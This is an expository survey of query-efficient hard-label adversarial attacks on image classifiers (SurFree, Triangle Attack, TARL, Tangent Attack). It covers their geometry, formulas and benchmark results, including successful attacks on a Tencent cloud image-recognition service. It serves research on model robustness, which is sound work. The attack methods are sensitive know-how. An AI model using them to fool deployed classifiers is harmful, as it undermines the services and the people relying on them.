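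Maho and colleagues didn't choose the variant with the lowest figure at 1,000 queries, 9.93. They preferred the one that was best at 100 queries because they were designing for small budgets. Keeping 25 percent of the coefficients gives a larger distortion than keeping 50 percent with the whole-image transform, but a smaller one with the two unshaped block variants, although they write that it is always larger.

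The flat-boundary model explains only part of these results. In that model, halving the number of dimensions can at most double what an average direction adds to 1/*d*², so the same number of directions can lower the distortion by at most a further factor of √2, about 1.41. Switching from pixels to the unshaped lower half of the block coefficients lowered it by a factor of 1.61. Some of the excess may come from θₘₐₓ, since the attack avoids its early run of failures when the directions are better.

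It is harder to explain why keeping a quarter of the whole-image coefficients worked poorly. By the same law, it would do worse than using pixels only if that quarter held less than half of the normal's length. Yet Li and colleagues had found half of the gradient's length in a suitable space with only a sixteenth of the dimensions. Maho and colleagues suggest only that the cut removed too many frequencies.

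### Interpolation on a curved boundary

SurFree has an optional extra step for boundaries that curve. When the binary search has found a boundary point at angle θ\*, the attack knows how far the boundary is from *o* at two angles: *d* at angle 0 and *d* cos θ\* at angle θ\*. It gets a third distance, δ, by a binary search towards *o* along the line at angle θ\*/2. It then fits a parabola to the three distances and finds the angle at which the parabola is lowest:

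θ̂ = (θ\*/4) × [4δ − *d*(cos θ\* + 3)] / [2δ − *d*(cos θ\* + 1)].

Another binary search towards *o*, at angle θ̂, gives one more boundary point, and the attack keeps the closest point it has found.

If the boundary is flat and the search has already found the best angle, the extra step does not find a closer point. With θ\* at 53.1 degrees in the running example, δ is 6.71 and the parabola is lowest at 47.1 degrees, where the boundary is 6.03 from *o*. The attack keeps the earlier point at distance 6 after running two more binary searches.

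Maho and colleagues tested the option on 100 images from MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. The network they attacked had 99.14 percent accuracy, and they drew directions in pixel space. They compared the standard attack with a version that stops at the first adversarial angle, and ran each with and without interpolation. Interpolation brought a large drop in some directions and little in others, so the results varied widely when they attacked one image 20 times. On average, the two extra searches slowed the attack more than they helped. Stopping at the first adversarial angle was competitive only at the beginning.

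The SurFree paper concludes that assuming a flat boundary is good enough for a fast early decrease in distortion. The experiment supports this for budgets up to 1,000 queries on MNIST, but it doesn't show that the boundary is flat, since a correction for curvature can be right and still use more queries than it saves. In the same experiments, the decay rate made no significant difference as long as it was above zero, and testing more than three angles on each side didn't help because the binary search refines the angle anyway.

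### The benchmark against HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA

For the main comparison, Maho and colleagues attacked 350 randomly chosen ImageNet images that ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with 69.76 percent accuracy, classified correctly. All attacks started from the same adversarial image, which matters because a lucky start can save hundreds of queries. HopSkipJump sampled its probes in pixel space, QEBA sampled from the lowest-frequency quarter of the whole-image DCT coefficients, and GeoDA used 5,625 of those coefficients.

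The table gives the share of images for which each attack reached a given distortion within the budget.

| Queries | Distortion at most | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 56% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| 500 | 10 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 500 | 5 | 7% | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 88% | 93% | 88% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |
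| 2,000 | 30 | 98% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 13% | 39% | 47% | 50% |

SurFree has the highest rate in every row, but its lead shrinks as the number of queries grows. At 500 queries, it brings 44 percent of the images to a distortion of 10 or less, compared with 32 percent for QEBA. At 2,000 queries, the next-best attack is 3 points behind. A rate near 50 percent measured on 350 images has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so leads of 1 to 3 points are weak evidence about which attack is better.

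Mean distortion follows the same pattern. SurFree's falls fastest, especially over the first 750 queries, but QEBA overtakes it at around 3,750. At 10,000 queries, mean distortion is 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA. The HopSkipJump figure is for a version that uses 10√*t* probes in iteration *t* instead of the usual 100√*t*. On MNIST, where SurFree searches in pixel space, it keeps its lead until about 5,000 queries.

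Only SurFree used the block transform, so the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the transform from the effect of searching without an estimated normal. When Maho and colleagues gave SurFree the whole-image transform, it led for only about 800 queries. Searching without an estimated normal therefore seems enough to explain the early lead, while much of the later lead comes from the block transform's better directions. Testing QEBA with probes drawn from block coefficients would have separated the two effects.

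The averages also hide large differences between images. Maho and colleagues show results for three images, which they picked as easy, medium and difficult for SurFree. After 1,000 queries on a picture of a chickadee, SurFree reached a distortion of 0.9, compared with 5.8 for GeoDA and 20.8 for QEBA. On a king penguin, SurFree reached 5.4, while GeoDA and QEBA both reached 2.6. On a warthog, SurFree reached 13.5, QEBA 13.6 and GeoDA 18.9.

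QEBA's poor result on the chickadee is an example of a weakness that Maho and colleagues noticed more generally. QEBA's adversarial images often keep the label of the starting image, here a stingray, even though any wrong label would count as a success. The attack can then get stuck in a local minimum far from the closest adversarial image.

SurFree took 7.8 seconds to make 1,000 queries on one image, compared with 4.1 for HopSkipJump, 9.6 for GeoDA and 9.8 for QEBA. These differences matter little to an attacker who pays a remote service for each query.

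### Older attacks on watermark detectors

Much of SurFree comes from research on digital watermarks. Someone who wants to remove a watermark with as little damage to the image as possible has the same problem as a hard-label attacker. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, showed that the two optimisation problems are equivalent. They found that the two research communities had developed similar attacks and defences in parallel without noticing.

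Maho and colleagues trace three techniques to watermarking papers that began to appear in 1997: binary search to reach the boundary, estimation of the boundary's normal, and the use of smaller search spaces. They consider HopSkipJump very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack of 2006, which makes tiny changes to an image on the detector's boundary and works out the boundary's slope and curvature from the detector's outputs.

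The direct ancestor of SurFree came out of the public contest Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), which asked participants to remove watermarks while keeping the images as intact as possible. *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest* (Piva and Barni, 2007) reports that the most successful method was the sensitivity attack, which probes the watermark detector. Several participants modified it for limited communication and time, much as later authors adapted hard-label attacks to small query budgets.

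*Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information* (Earl, 2007) describes an attack made for the contest that follows the boundary instead of estimating its normal. Earl wanted the method to work even where a hyperplane approximates the boundary poorly, whereas Maho and colleagues made the same choice in SurFree to save queries, and derived their circle by assuming a hyperplane. SurFree also takes from Earl its interpolation step and the idea of scaling search directions by how visible a change would be.

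In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) removed watermarks with 2,000 queries per image using CGBA, a later attack that searches the same semicircular path as SurFree.

SurFree also builds on Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced it. Each step begins with a random perturbation whose length is a small fraction δ of the current distortion (not the δ in the interpolation formula). The attacker adjusts the result to be the same distance from *o* as before and queries it. If it is adversarial, the attacker moves it towards *o* by a fraction ε of the distance and queries again. If either query fails, the attacker draws a new perturbation.

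The attack adjusts its two step sizes separately. Where the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the perturbation, about half of the sideways moves should be adversarial, so the attack shrinks the sideways step size δ if far fewer succeed. It adjusts the inward step size ε according to how often the inward moves succeed, and it has converged when ε approaches zero. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, though far fewer were enough to make the changes almost invisible.

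In SurFree's coordinates, the second query of such a step has an angle of about δ radians and a reduction of α = ε. On the circle, the angle determines the reduction, so a sideways move of δ comes with an inward move of 1 − cos δ, or about δ²/2. For δ = 0.1, the inward move is about half a percent.

SurFree also makes fuller use of each direction. In the running example, a successful step of Boundary Attack with δ = 0.1 and the matching ε takes two queries and reduces the distance from 10 to 9.95. Boundary Attack then draws a new direction, even though the current plane contains an adversarial image at distance 6. SurFree uses six queries on the same plane and reaches 7.70. It also tries the opposite side when the first side fails, and it keeps new directions perpendicular to recent ones.

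The last of these changes probably matters least on ImageNet. An unshaped random direction in 150,528 dimensions has, on average, less than a thousandth of its squared length in the space spanned by the previous 100 directions. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the share is about 13 percent, so remembering those directions prevents a noticeable amount of repeated searching.

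## Triangle Attack: searching a family of arcs without returning to the boundary

SurFree uses six queries to reject a random direction and up to ten halvings to refine a successful one. Triangle Attack, which Wang and colleagues published a year later, uses fewer queries for both steps. It rejects a plane after two failed queries. After a success, it searches only roughly and then moves on to another plane, even if the new adversarial image is still some way from the boundary.

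### The triangle

Any attack that replaces one adversarial image with another forms a triangle. Its corners are the original image *o*, the current adversarial image *a* and the next candidate *z*. The letter *a* replaces *b* here because this image need not lie on the boundary. Let α be the angle at *z* and β the angle at *o*, so that the angle at *a* is 180° − α − β. (In SurFree's formula, α stood for the fractional reduction in distortion. Here it is an angle.)

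By the law of sines, the length of each side is proportional to the sine of the opposite angle. The side from *o* to *a* is the current distortion *d*, and it lies opposite α. The side from *o* to *z* is the new distortion *d*′, and it lies opposite the angle at *a*. Therefore

*d*′ = *d* sin(180° − α − β) / sin α = *d* (cos β + cot α sin β).

The longer of two sides always lies opposite the larger angle, so *d*′ is smaller than *d* exactly when 180° − α − β is smaller than α, or

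β + 2α > 180°.

If the two sides of this inequality are equal, the triangle is isosceles and the new image is as far from *o* as the old one. The condition deals only with distance, so the attacker still needs a query to find out whether *z* is adversarial.

### A family of arcs

Triangle Attack changes α slowly and searches over β. By the inscribed-angle theorem, all the points on one side of the line from *o* to *a* whose lines to *o* and *a* meet at the same angle α lie on one circular arc through *o* and *a*. Fixing α selects an arc, and changing β moves the candidate along it. At α = 90° the arc is a semicircle whose diameter runs from *o* to *a*, and the distance formula becomes *d*′ = *d* cos β. This is SurFree's circle, with β in place of θ.

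Wang and colleagues keep α within 0.1 radians of a right angle (about 84.3 to 95.7 degrees), so the other arcs stay close to the circle. When *d* is 10, the semicircle rises 5 units above the axis, and the arcs at the two limits rise 5.53 and 4.52 units.

If the boundary is flat and *a* lies on it, the semicircle is also the best arc in the family. The boundary makes an angle of 90° − ψ with the line from *a* to *o*, where ψ is the tilt of the normal, as before. A candidate on the correct side is adversarial if the angle at *a* is at least that large, which means

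α + β ≤ 90° + ψ.

The two sides are equal at the last adversarial image on the arc. Its distance from *o* is *d* cos ψ / sin α, compared with *d* cos ψ on the semicircle. At the extreme values of α, the distance is half a percent larger than on the semicircle. Adjusting α can therefore help only if the boundary is curved or *a* is not on it.

### One plane, in three to six queries

Triangle Attack finds its first boundary point in the usual way. It then repeats these steps:

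1. Draw a random line through *o* that varies only the lowest tenth of the image's frequencies. This line and *a* determine the search plane.
2. Query the candidate at the smallest permitted β, which is 180° − 2α or 11.25 degrees, whichever is larger. If it fails, query its mirror image at −β. If both fail, return to step 1.
3. If either succeeds, run a binary search on β for a larger angle that still works. The upper limit is 90° or 180° − α, whichever is smaller. At each halving, query the midpoint and, if it fails, its mirror image. Stop after two halvings and make the best adversarial image the new *a*.

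The upper limit on β keeps the candidate from passing to the far side of *o* and ensures that the three angles form a triangle. The lower limit is nearly always 11.25°, because 180° − 2α exceeds this only when α is below about 84.4°. The law-of-sines condition therefore rules out very little in practice.

The search uses two queries on a plane where it fails and three to six on a plane where it succeeds. With α at 90 degrees, it can end at 11, 31, 51 or 70 degrees, which would reduce the distortion by 2, 14, 37 or 66 percent. Random directions in an image space usually have small tilts, so most successful planes should give the smallest of these reductions.

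The attack starts with α at 90 degrees. Each adversarial query raises α by 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees), and each failure lowers it by one twentieth as much. Wang and colleagues chose unequal changes because failures are much more common than successes. On average, α rises if more than one query in 21 is adversarial. From 90 degrees, α reaches its upper limit after ten successes in a row and its lower limit after 200 failures in a row.

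### Two steps of the running example

In the running example, *a* starts at distance 10 and the best point in the first plane is at distance 6. The second plane uses the direction *v*₂ from the three-dimensional version, which lowers the minimum distance to 3. The table is computed by updating α after every query and assuming that the first direction tried in each plane has the right sign.

| Plane | Query | α | β | Distance from *o* | Adversarial? |
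|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 90.0° | 11.25° | 9.81 | yes |
| first | 2 | 90.6° | 50.3° | 6.31 | yes |
| first | 3 | 91.1° | 69.9° | 3.25 | no |
| first | 4 | 91.1° | −69.9° | 3.26 | no |
| second | 5 | 91.1° | 11.25° | 6.16 | yes |
| second | 6 | 91.7° | 49.8° | 3.93 | yes |
| second | 7 | 92.2° | 69.1° | 2.02 | no |
| second | 8 | 92.2° | −69.1° | 2.03 | no |

Triangle Attack reaches 6.31 in the first plane after four queries, while SurFree, which stopped at 40 degrees, reached 7.70 after six. This advantage depends on the example's unusually large tilt.

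### Why the attack doesn't return to the boundary

After the search in the first plane, the adversarial image is at distance 6.31 from *o*, and the boundary on the straight line back to *o* is at 6.01. HopSkipJump would run a binary search to move the image to the boundary before continuing. Triangle Attack skips this step, which can help the search in the next plane, because a candidate is more likely to be adversarial when the attack starts some way inside the adversarial region.

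The gap is larger after the second plane, where the image is at 3.93 and the boundary at 3.05. A binary search would be worthwhile there if the attack were about to end. The gaps should be much smaller in planes with typical tilts. If ψ is 12 degrees and *a* is on the boundary, the candidate at 11.25 degrees is at 98.1 percent of the old distance and the boundary in the same direction is at 97.8 percent, so several queries would gain only 0.3 percent.

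Starting inside the adversarial region also gives some reason to let α exceed 90 degrees. If the boundary is flat, the lines from *o* and *a* to the boundary point closest to *o* then meet at an obtuse angle, so that point lies on a slightly flatter arc than the semicircle. In the second plane of the example, the arc through this point has an α of 91.6 degrees.

Wang and colleagues tested the decision to stay off the boundary by adding a binary search towards it after each plane where the attack succeeded, and varying the number of halvings. The success rate within a fixed query budget was highest with no halvings and fell steadily as they added more, especially for the smallest permitted distortion. The experiment changes only one part of the attack, so it is good evidence that these searches aren't worth their queries in Triangle Attack. It doesn't show the same for attacks that need a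 boundary point to estimate a normal.

### Tests on ImageNet and a cloud service

Wang and colleagues measure distortion as root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the Euclidean distance divided by the square root of the number of colour values. For an image of the usual size, an RMSE of 0.01 is a Euclidean distance of 3.9, and an RMSE of 0.05 is 19.4. They attacked 200 correctly classified ImageNet images on each of five convolutional networks, with 1,000 queries per image. The table gives the share of images for which each attack stayed within the limit.

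| Network | SurFree, RMSE 0.05 | Triangle Attack, RMSE 0.05 | SurFree, RMSE 0.01 | Triangle Attack, RMSE 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 67.5% | 81.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 94.0% | 36.0% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.5% | 88.5% | 27.0% | 40.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.0% | 92.5% | 29.0% | 43.5% |

Triangle Attack leads in every pairing. On ResNet-18 at the stricter limit, its 15.5-point lead is about three times the standard error for samples of this size. The 5-point lead on VGG-16 is about one standard error. Wang and colleagues repeated the VGG-16 comparison on 1,000 images and found a smaller difference at the stricter limit, 39.7 percent against 36.5 percent. They did not repeat it on the networks where the lead was largest.

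Success rates also depend on the experimental set-up, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable. In their own benchmark, Maho and colleagues report a rate of 31 percent for SurFree on ResNet-18 with a distortion of 5 or less, while Wang and colleagues report a higher rate, 36 percent, under a stricter limit of 3.9.

Triangle Attack also outperformed SurFree in an independent comparison of attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, reported in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025). After 2,000 queries, mean distortion on Inception-v4 was 25.9 for Triangle Attack and 38.5 for SurFree. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, it was 12.1 and 19.0. However, Xu and colleagues report the same Inception-v4 result for SurFree and mark it as a run without dimension reduction. Much of this lead may therefore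 come from Triangle Attack's low-frequency directions.

Wang and colleagues also attacked an image-recognition service on Tencent's cloud, using only 20 images because of the cost. The table gives the number of successes at an RMSE of 0.01.

| Attack | 200 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| QEBA | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| GeoDA | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| SurFree | 5 | 8 | 10 |
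| Triangle Attack | 8 | 12 | 13 |

The test shows that the attack works on a deployed service and makes most of its progress early. Wang and colleagues write that it succeeds on more images with 500 queries than the best competitor does with 1,000. This holds at an RMSE of 0.05, where the counts are 17 and 14, but at 0.01 Triangle Attack and GeoDA tie at 12. With 20 images, a difference of one or two successes is weak evidence that one attack is better.

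### How much comes from the triangle?

Wang and colleagues tested four versions of the attack on ResNet-18 that differ in where they draw the random line and where they build the triangle. The table gives the success rate within 1,000 queries.

| Version | RMSE 0.1 | RMSE 0.05 | RMSE 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| line and triangle in pixel space | 39.5% | 17.5% | 3.0% |
| line from frequency space, triangle in pixel space | 97.5% | 73.0% | 22.5% |
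| line and triangle in the full frequency space | 98.5% | 85.0% | 25.5% |
| line and triangle in low frequencies (the standard attack) | 100.0% | 94.0% | 51.5% |

All four versions use the same triangle geometry, yet the pixel version almost always fails at the strictest limit. If the DCT is orthonormal, as it usually is in image processing, the improvement over the pixel version must come mainly from the directions searched. An orthonormal transform preserves every length and angle, so a triangle built from frequency coefficients is the same triangle in pixels. Searching in frequency space therefore can't itself explain the improvement, although Wang and colleagues give it as part of the reason.

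The large gap between the first and third versions could be due to how the attack draws directions. Wang and colleagues draw what they call a line of dimension 3, which presumably means a direction that changes only three coefficients. Such a direction changes three isolated colour values in pixel space, but in frequency space it adds three wave patterns, each spread over many pixels, which a classifier is more likely to respond to. If directions were drawn uniformly from the whole space, they would have the same distribution in pixels and in frequencies.

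Success fell as they raised this dimension from 1 to 10. Under the flat-boundary model, directions that mix thousands of coefficients all contain a similarly small share of the normal, while the share varies much more among directions that use only a few. This may explain the drop, because Triangle Attack ignores small tilts and so benefits from a few very good directions even if many others are useless.

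The second version's result is harder to explain. With an orthonormal transform, building the triangle in pixels should make no difference, so this version should match either the third or the fourth. But at an RMSE of 0.05 it is 12 points behind the third and 21 behind the fourth. The cause could be a difference in implementation, such as how each version keeps colour values within their permitted range.

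Restricting the search to low frequencies raises the success rate at the strictest limit from 25.5 to 51.5 percent. Wang and colleagues found that keeping a larger share of the frequencies generally lowered the success rate, while Maho and colleagues had found the opposite for SurFree with a whole-image DCT. The best share therefore seems to depend on both the classifier and how the attack combines the coefficients.

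Widening the range of α lowered the success rate, so there is little evidence that the extra arcs help. The two-query rejection and staying off the boundary are more plausible reasons for any real advantage over SurFree. Wang and colleagues did not run both attacks with the same directions, which would be necessary to measure that advantage. Better directions alone had greatly improved SurFree's results, so they could also explain most of Triangle Attack's 15.5-point lead on ResNet-18.

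### The stall at high budgets

Wang and colleagues also gave the attacks up to 10,000 queries on ResNet-18. At an RMSE of 0.01, Triangle Attack reached success rates below 50 percent with fewer queries than the other attacks, but it never exceeded 60 percent. They accept this because they designed the attack for small budgets. They expect gradient-estimating attacks to find closer images when queries are plentiful.

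The fixed lower limit on β is a likely cause of the stall. With α at 90 degrees and *a* on a flat boundary, a plane helps only if its tilt is at least 11.25 degrees. Lowering α reduces this minimum to about 5.6 degrees at best, but the first successful candidate is then no closer to *o* than *a* is. The tilts also shrink as the attack approaches the closest adversarial image. A direction with a tilt of 11.25 degrees at 20 times the minimum distortion has a tilt of only 2.8 degrees at 5 times the minimum. SurFree can still use directions with such small tilts because it reduces its test angles after each failure.

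The low-frequency restriction could also stop the distortion from falling. Both explanations come from the flat-boundary model, and Wang and colleagues tested neither.

Their remedy is a hybrid that runs Triangle Attack for 2,000 queries and then adds the normal estimation from QEBA. At an RMSE of 0.01, the hybrid reached 95 percent success with 7,000 queries, while the best existing attack reached 92 percent with 9,000. Triangle Attack thus works well as a fast first stage. QEBA also draws its probes from a reduced space, so the hybrid's success suggests that reducing the space does not by itself cause the stall.

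### What the 2024 correction changed

The rule for adjusting α rests on the proposition that, for the same β, a larger α gives a smaller distortion and a smaller α makes it easier to find an adversarial image. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, showed that the second claim is false for some boundary shapes.

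With β fixed, decreasing α moves the candidate outwards along a straight ray from *o*. The second part of the proposition therefore assumes that a ray never leaves the adversarial region after entering it. This is true for a flat boundary, but a ray can cross a pocket of adversarial images and come out on the other side.

Meng and colleagues draw two such cases. In one, the ray passes through two separate adversarial stretches, and the update of α settles at the inner edge of the outer stretch and misses the closer one. In the other, the candidate starts beyond the only adversarial stretch. Each failure lowers α and moves the candidate further out, although raising α would have led to an adversarial image.

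The error is in the assumption about where adversarial images lie, and it does not affect the law of sines, the condition β + 2α > 180° or the arcs. Its practical effect is smaller than it appears in the drawings, because they hold β fixed while α changes freely. The actual attack leaves a plane after two initial failures, and each failure lowers α by only 0.03 degrees. A wrong update wastes queries, but it can hardly keep the attack in one plane for its whole query budget.

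Meng and colleagues kept the planes and the search over β and replaced only the update of α. Their version, TARL, uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. The states are possible values of α, and the actions raise or lower α. The attack usually takes the action with the higher expected reward but sometimes explores instead. It updates the table after each query.

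The paper gives two different rewards. In the text, an adversarial image receives 1 divided by its distortion and a failure receives 0, so closer images score higher. In the pseudocode, an adversarial image receives minus its distortion and a failure still receives 0, which would steer the attack towards failures. The text presumably gives the intended version. Even with that reward, the table records only α, not the plane, so it can show which values tend to work across many planes but not the shape of the boundary in a new one.

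Meng and colleagues compared TARL at 500 queries with Triangle Attack at 1,000, using 1,000 images for each of nine ImageNet classifiers. At an RMSE of 0.01, TARL's success rate was lower on every classifier, by 4.4 points on average. On ResNet-18, TARL succeeded on 40.9 percent of images and Triangle Attack on 45.4 percent. The average difference shrank to 3.1 points at an RMSE of 0.05 and 1.1 points at 0.1. TARL had the higher success rate on all nine classifiers only at an RMSE of 0.5, where a typical colour value changes by half its full range and both attacks succeed on at least 98.9 percent of images.

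These results don't show whether the new update helps, because Meng and colleagues did not report Triangle Attack's success rate at 500 queries. The original attack might have lost just as little with half the queries. In the Tencent test, it succeeded on 12 images within 500 queries, and the next 500 added only one more.

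## Tangent Attack: a better jump from an estimated normal

SurFree and Triangle Attack save queries by never estimating the boundary's normal. Tangent Attack, which Ma and colleagues published in 2021, estimates it as HopSkipJump does, from 100 random probes around the boundary point in the first iteration and 100√*t* in iteration *t*. It differs from HopSkipJump only in the jump that follows, which goes to a point chosen so that the binary search back towards the original image should end closer to that image.

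### The jump along the normal

HopSkipJump jumps from the boundary point *b* along the estimated normal *n* to *g* = *b* + *R n*, then searches back towards the original image *o*. The step length *R* starts at *d*/√*t*, where *d* is the current distortion, and halves until *g* is adversarial. Chen and colleagues chose this schedule after proving a convergence theorem for an attacker who knows the true gradient. The theorem covers steps of *d*/*t*^*q* with *q* strictly between ½ and 1, but the attack uses *q* = ½, just outside that range.

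Ma and colleagues asked whether *g* is the best point to reach with a step of that length. They use a half-ball of radius *R* around *b*, on the adversarial side of the boundary, to estimate where the attacker can expect to find adversarial images. They call it a virtual hemisphere because the attacker never has to search it. HopSkipJump always jumps to the top of this hemisphere.

### The optimal-tangent theorem

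The theorem assumes that the boundary is flat and has normal *n*. Of all the points in the half-ball, the best one to jump to is then a point *k* where a line from *o* just touches the curved surface. In three or more dimensions there are infinitely many such tangent points. The best one is the one farthest from the boundary:

maximise (*k* − *b*)·*n*

subject to (*k* − *b*)·(*o* − *k*) = 0, ‖*k* − *b*‖ = *R* and (*k* − *b*)·*n* ≥ 0.

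The first constraint makes the line from *o* a tangent, the second puts *k* on the surface, and the third keeps *k* on the adversarial side. The solution lies in the plane that contains *o*, *b* and the direction *n*.

The proof first shows that the attacker only needs to consider points in this plane. The half-ball is convex and symmetric about the plane, so if it contains a point off the plane, it also contains that point's mirror image and the midpoint between the two. The midpoint lies in the plane, at the same height above the boundary as the original point. If a search from the original point towards *o* ends at some boundary point, a search from the midpoint therefore ends at that boundary point's projection onto the plane. The projection is no farther from *o*, because projecting onto a plane through *o* can't increase the distance to *o*.

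The rest is a matter of angles. Let ψ be the angle between *n* and the line from *o* to *b*, as before. A line that leaves *o* at an angle θ to that line, on the side towards which the normal tilts, meets the boundary at a distance of

*d* cos ψ / cos(ψ − θ).

This distance falls as θ rises towards ψ. A line on the other side meets the boundary farther away than *b*, so it is never useful. The attacker wants the largest θ for which the line still touches the half-ball, which is the angle of the tangent. The argument holds only if this angle is at most ψ, or equivalently *R* ≤ *d* sin ψ. If *R* is larger, the tangent point is on the non-adversarial side.

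Ma and colleagues also give the tangent point in closed form, so the attacker doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem in hundreds of thousands of dimensions:

*k* = *b* + *R* (cos γ · *m* + sin γ · *n*), with γ = arccos(*R*/*d*) − (90° − ψ) and cos ψ = (*b* − *o*)·*n*/*d*.

Here *m* is the unit vector along the boundary from *b* towards the foot of the perpendicular from *o*, and γ is the angle between the boundary and the line from *b* to *k*.

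The first constraint puts a right angle at *k* in the triangle with corners *o*, *k* and *b*, so *k* lies on SurFree's circle. Its angle there satisfies sin θ = *R*/*d*, and the closed form reduces to SurFree's formula,

*k* = *o* + *d* cos θ (cos θ · *u* + sin θ · *v*),

with *u* pointing from *o* to *b* as before and *v* now the part of *n* perpendicular to *u*, rescaled to length 1. The estimated normal thus determines only the search plane and the side of the axis. How far along the circle the attacker jumps depends on *R* alone.

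### The running example with an exact normal

In the running example, *b* is at (10, 0), the normal is (0.6, 0.8), and the closest adversarial image is 6 units from *o*. The table shows where each jump lands and how far from *o* the binary search then ends.

| *R* | Jump along the normal | Final distance | Tangent point | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (11.2, 1.6) | 8.49 | (9.6, 1.96) | 8.02 |
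| 5 | (13, 4) | 7.42 | (7.5, 4.33) | 6.52 |
| 8 | (14.8, 6.4) | 6.91 | (3.6, 4.8) | 6.00 |
| 10 | (16, 8) | 6.71 | (0, 0) | not adversarial |

With *R* = 5, the tangent point is the same image that SurFree queries at 30 degrees. SurFree would continue around the circle from there, while Tangent Attack moves straight towards *o* and meets the boundary at a distance of 6.52.

Neither jump reaches 6 at *R* = 2 or *R* = 5 because neither turns the search line far enough. The closest adversarial image lies at 53.1 degrees from the axis. With *R* = 5, the line from *o* to the tangent point is at 30 degrees and the line from *o* to *g* is at 17.1 degrees. With *R* = 2, these angles are 11.5 and 8.1 degrees. The tangent line reaches 53.1 degrees at *R* = 8, but the line to *g* only approaches that angle as *R* grows without limit.

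An attacker who could fully trust the normal wouldn't need either jump. A search from *o* along *n*, as in GeoDA, would immediately find the point at distance 6. But 100 probes in the full image space typically give an estimate with a cosine of only 0.02 with the true normal. Searching along that estimate reaches a flat boundary at 50 times the minimum distance. Jumping a limited distance from a known adversarial image is much safer.

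### Halving the radius

Tangent Attack starts with the same radius as HopSkipJump, *R* = *d*/√*t*. It queries the tangent point and halves *R* until that point is adversarial, then runs a binary search from there towards *o*. Each halving takes one query, compared with the hundred or more probes that precede it.

In the first iteration *R* equals *d*, so the half-ball reaches *o* and the tangent point is *o*. The first test in the published pseudocode therefore always fails. If the running example describes the first iteration, Tangent Attack moves on to *R* = 5 and ends at 6.52, while HopSkipJump can use *R* = 10 immediately and ends at 6.71. This gap is much smaller than the one at equal radii, which is the case the theorem covers. Both attacks would start with *R* = 5 in the fourth iteration and with *R* = 2 in the twenty-fifth.

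The test also guarantees Tangent Attack some progress whenever the tangent point is adversarial. That point is √(*d*² − *R*²) from *o*, which is always less than *d*, so the attacker has a closer adversarial image before the binary search begins, whatever the shape of the boundary. HopSkipJump lacks this guarantee because *g* is usually farther from *o* than *b* is.

The safeguard matters most when the estimate is poor. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attacker is at 20 times the minimum distortion. With a cosine of 0.02, the boundary's tilt in the search plane is about 22 degrees. The estimated normal is almost perpendicular to the line from *o* to *b*, so HopSkipJump's first jump, with *R* = *d*, turns the line of search by about 45 degrees. This is too far, and the distortion rises from 20 to 20.2 times the minimum. The query at *g* doesn't reveal the mistake, because on a flat boundary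 any step that points even slightly into the adversarial region gets an adversarial answer.

Tangent Attack's tests correspond to angles of 90, 30 and 14.5 degrees. The first two fail. The third succeeds and reduces the distortion to 18.7 times the minimum, compared with 18.6 times at the best point in the plane.

As *R* shrinks relative to *d* in later iterations, the two jumps become almost the same. With a poor estimate and *R* = *d*/5, the search lines are at 11.3 and 11.5 degrees. Under the flat-boundary model, most of the benefit in large image spaces should therefore come in the first few iterations. Ma and colleagues don't make this argument, but it fits much of what they measured.

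### The semi-ellipsoid version

If the boundary bends towards the adversarial side, the tangent point may no longer be the best one. The attacker could keep halving *R* until the boundary looks flat at that scale, but small steps slow the attack down. Ma and colleagues' generalised version of the attack instead stretches the half-ball into half an ellipsoid, with radius *L* along the normal and a smaller radius *S* along the boundary. It sets *L* in the same way as *R*, then calculates *S* from the radius ratio *r* = *L*/*S*.

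The tangent point again lies in the plane of *o*, *b* and *n*. With *b* as the origin, let *x* be a point's position along the boundary and *z* its height above it, and let *o* be at (*x*₀, *z*₀). The tangent point solves two equations:

*x*²/*S*² + *z*²/*L*² = 1 and *x x*₀/*S*² + *z z*₀/*L*² = 1.

The first equation puts the point on the ellipse, and the second makes the line from *o* tangent to the ellipse at that point. The equations have two solutions, and the attack takes the one with positive *z*.

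A ratio of *r* = 1 gives the original Tangent Attack. As *r* grows, the ellipsoid narrows to a line along the normal and the tangent point moves towards HopSkipJump's *g*, so the semi-ellipsoid version is a compromise between the two jumps. With *L* = 5 in the running example, the tangent point is 1.96 above the boundary for *r* = 1, 2.33 for *r* = 1.1 and 3.32 for *r* = 1.5. The extra height gives more clearance over a boundary that bends upwards, but on a flat boundary it makes the result worse, with final distances of 6.52, 6.65 and 6.97 for the same three ratios.

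The compromise also weakens the safeguard. At *r* = 1.5, the tangent point in this example is 10.8 from *o*, farther than *b*, so finding that the point is adversarial no longer guarantees progress.

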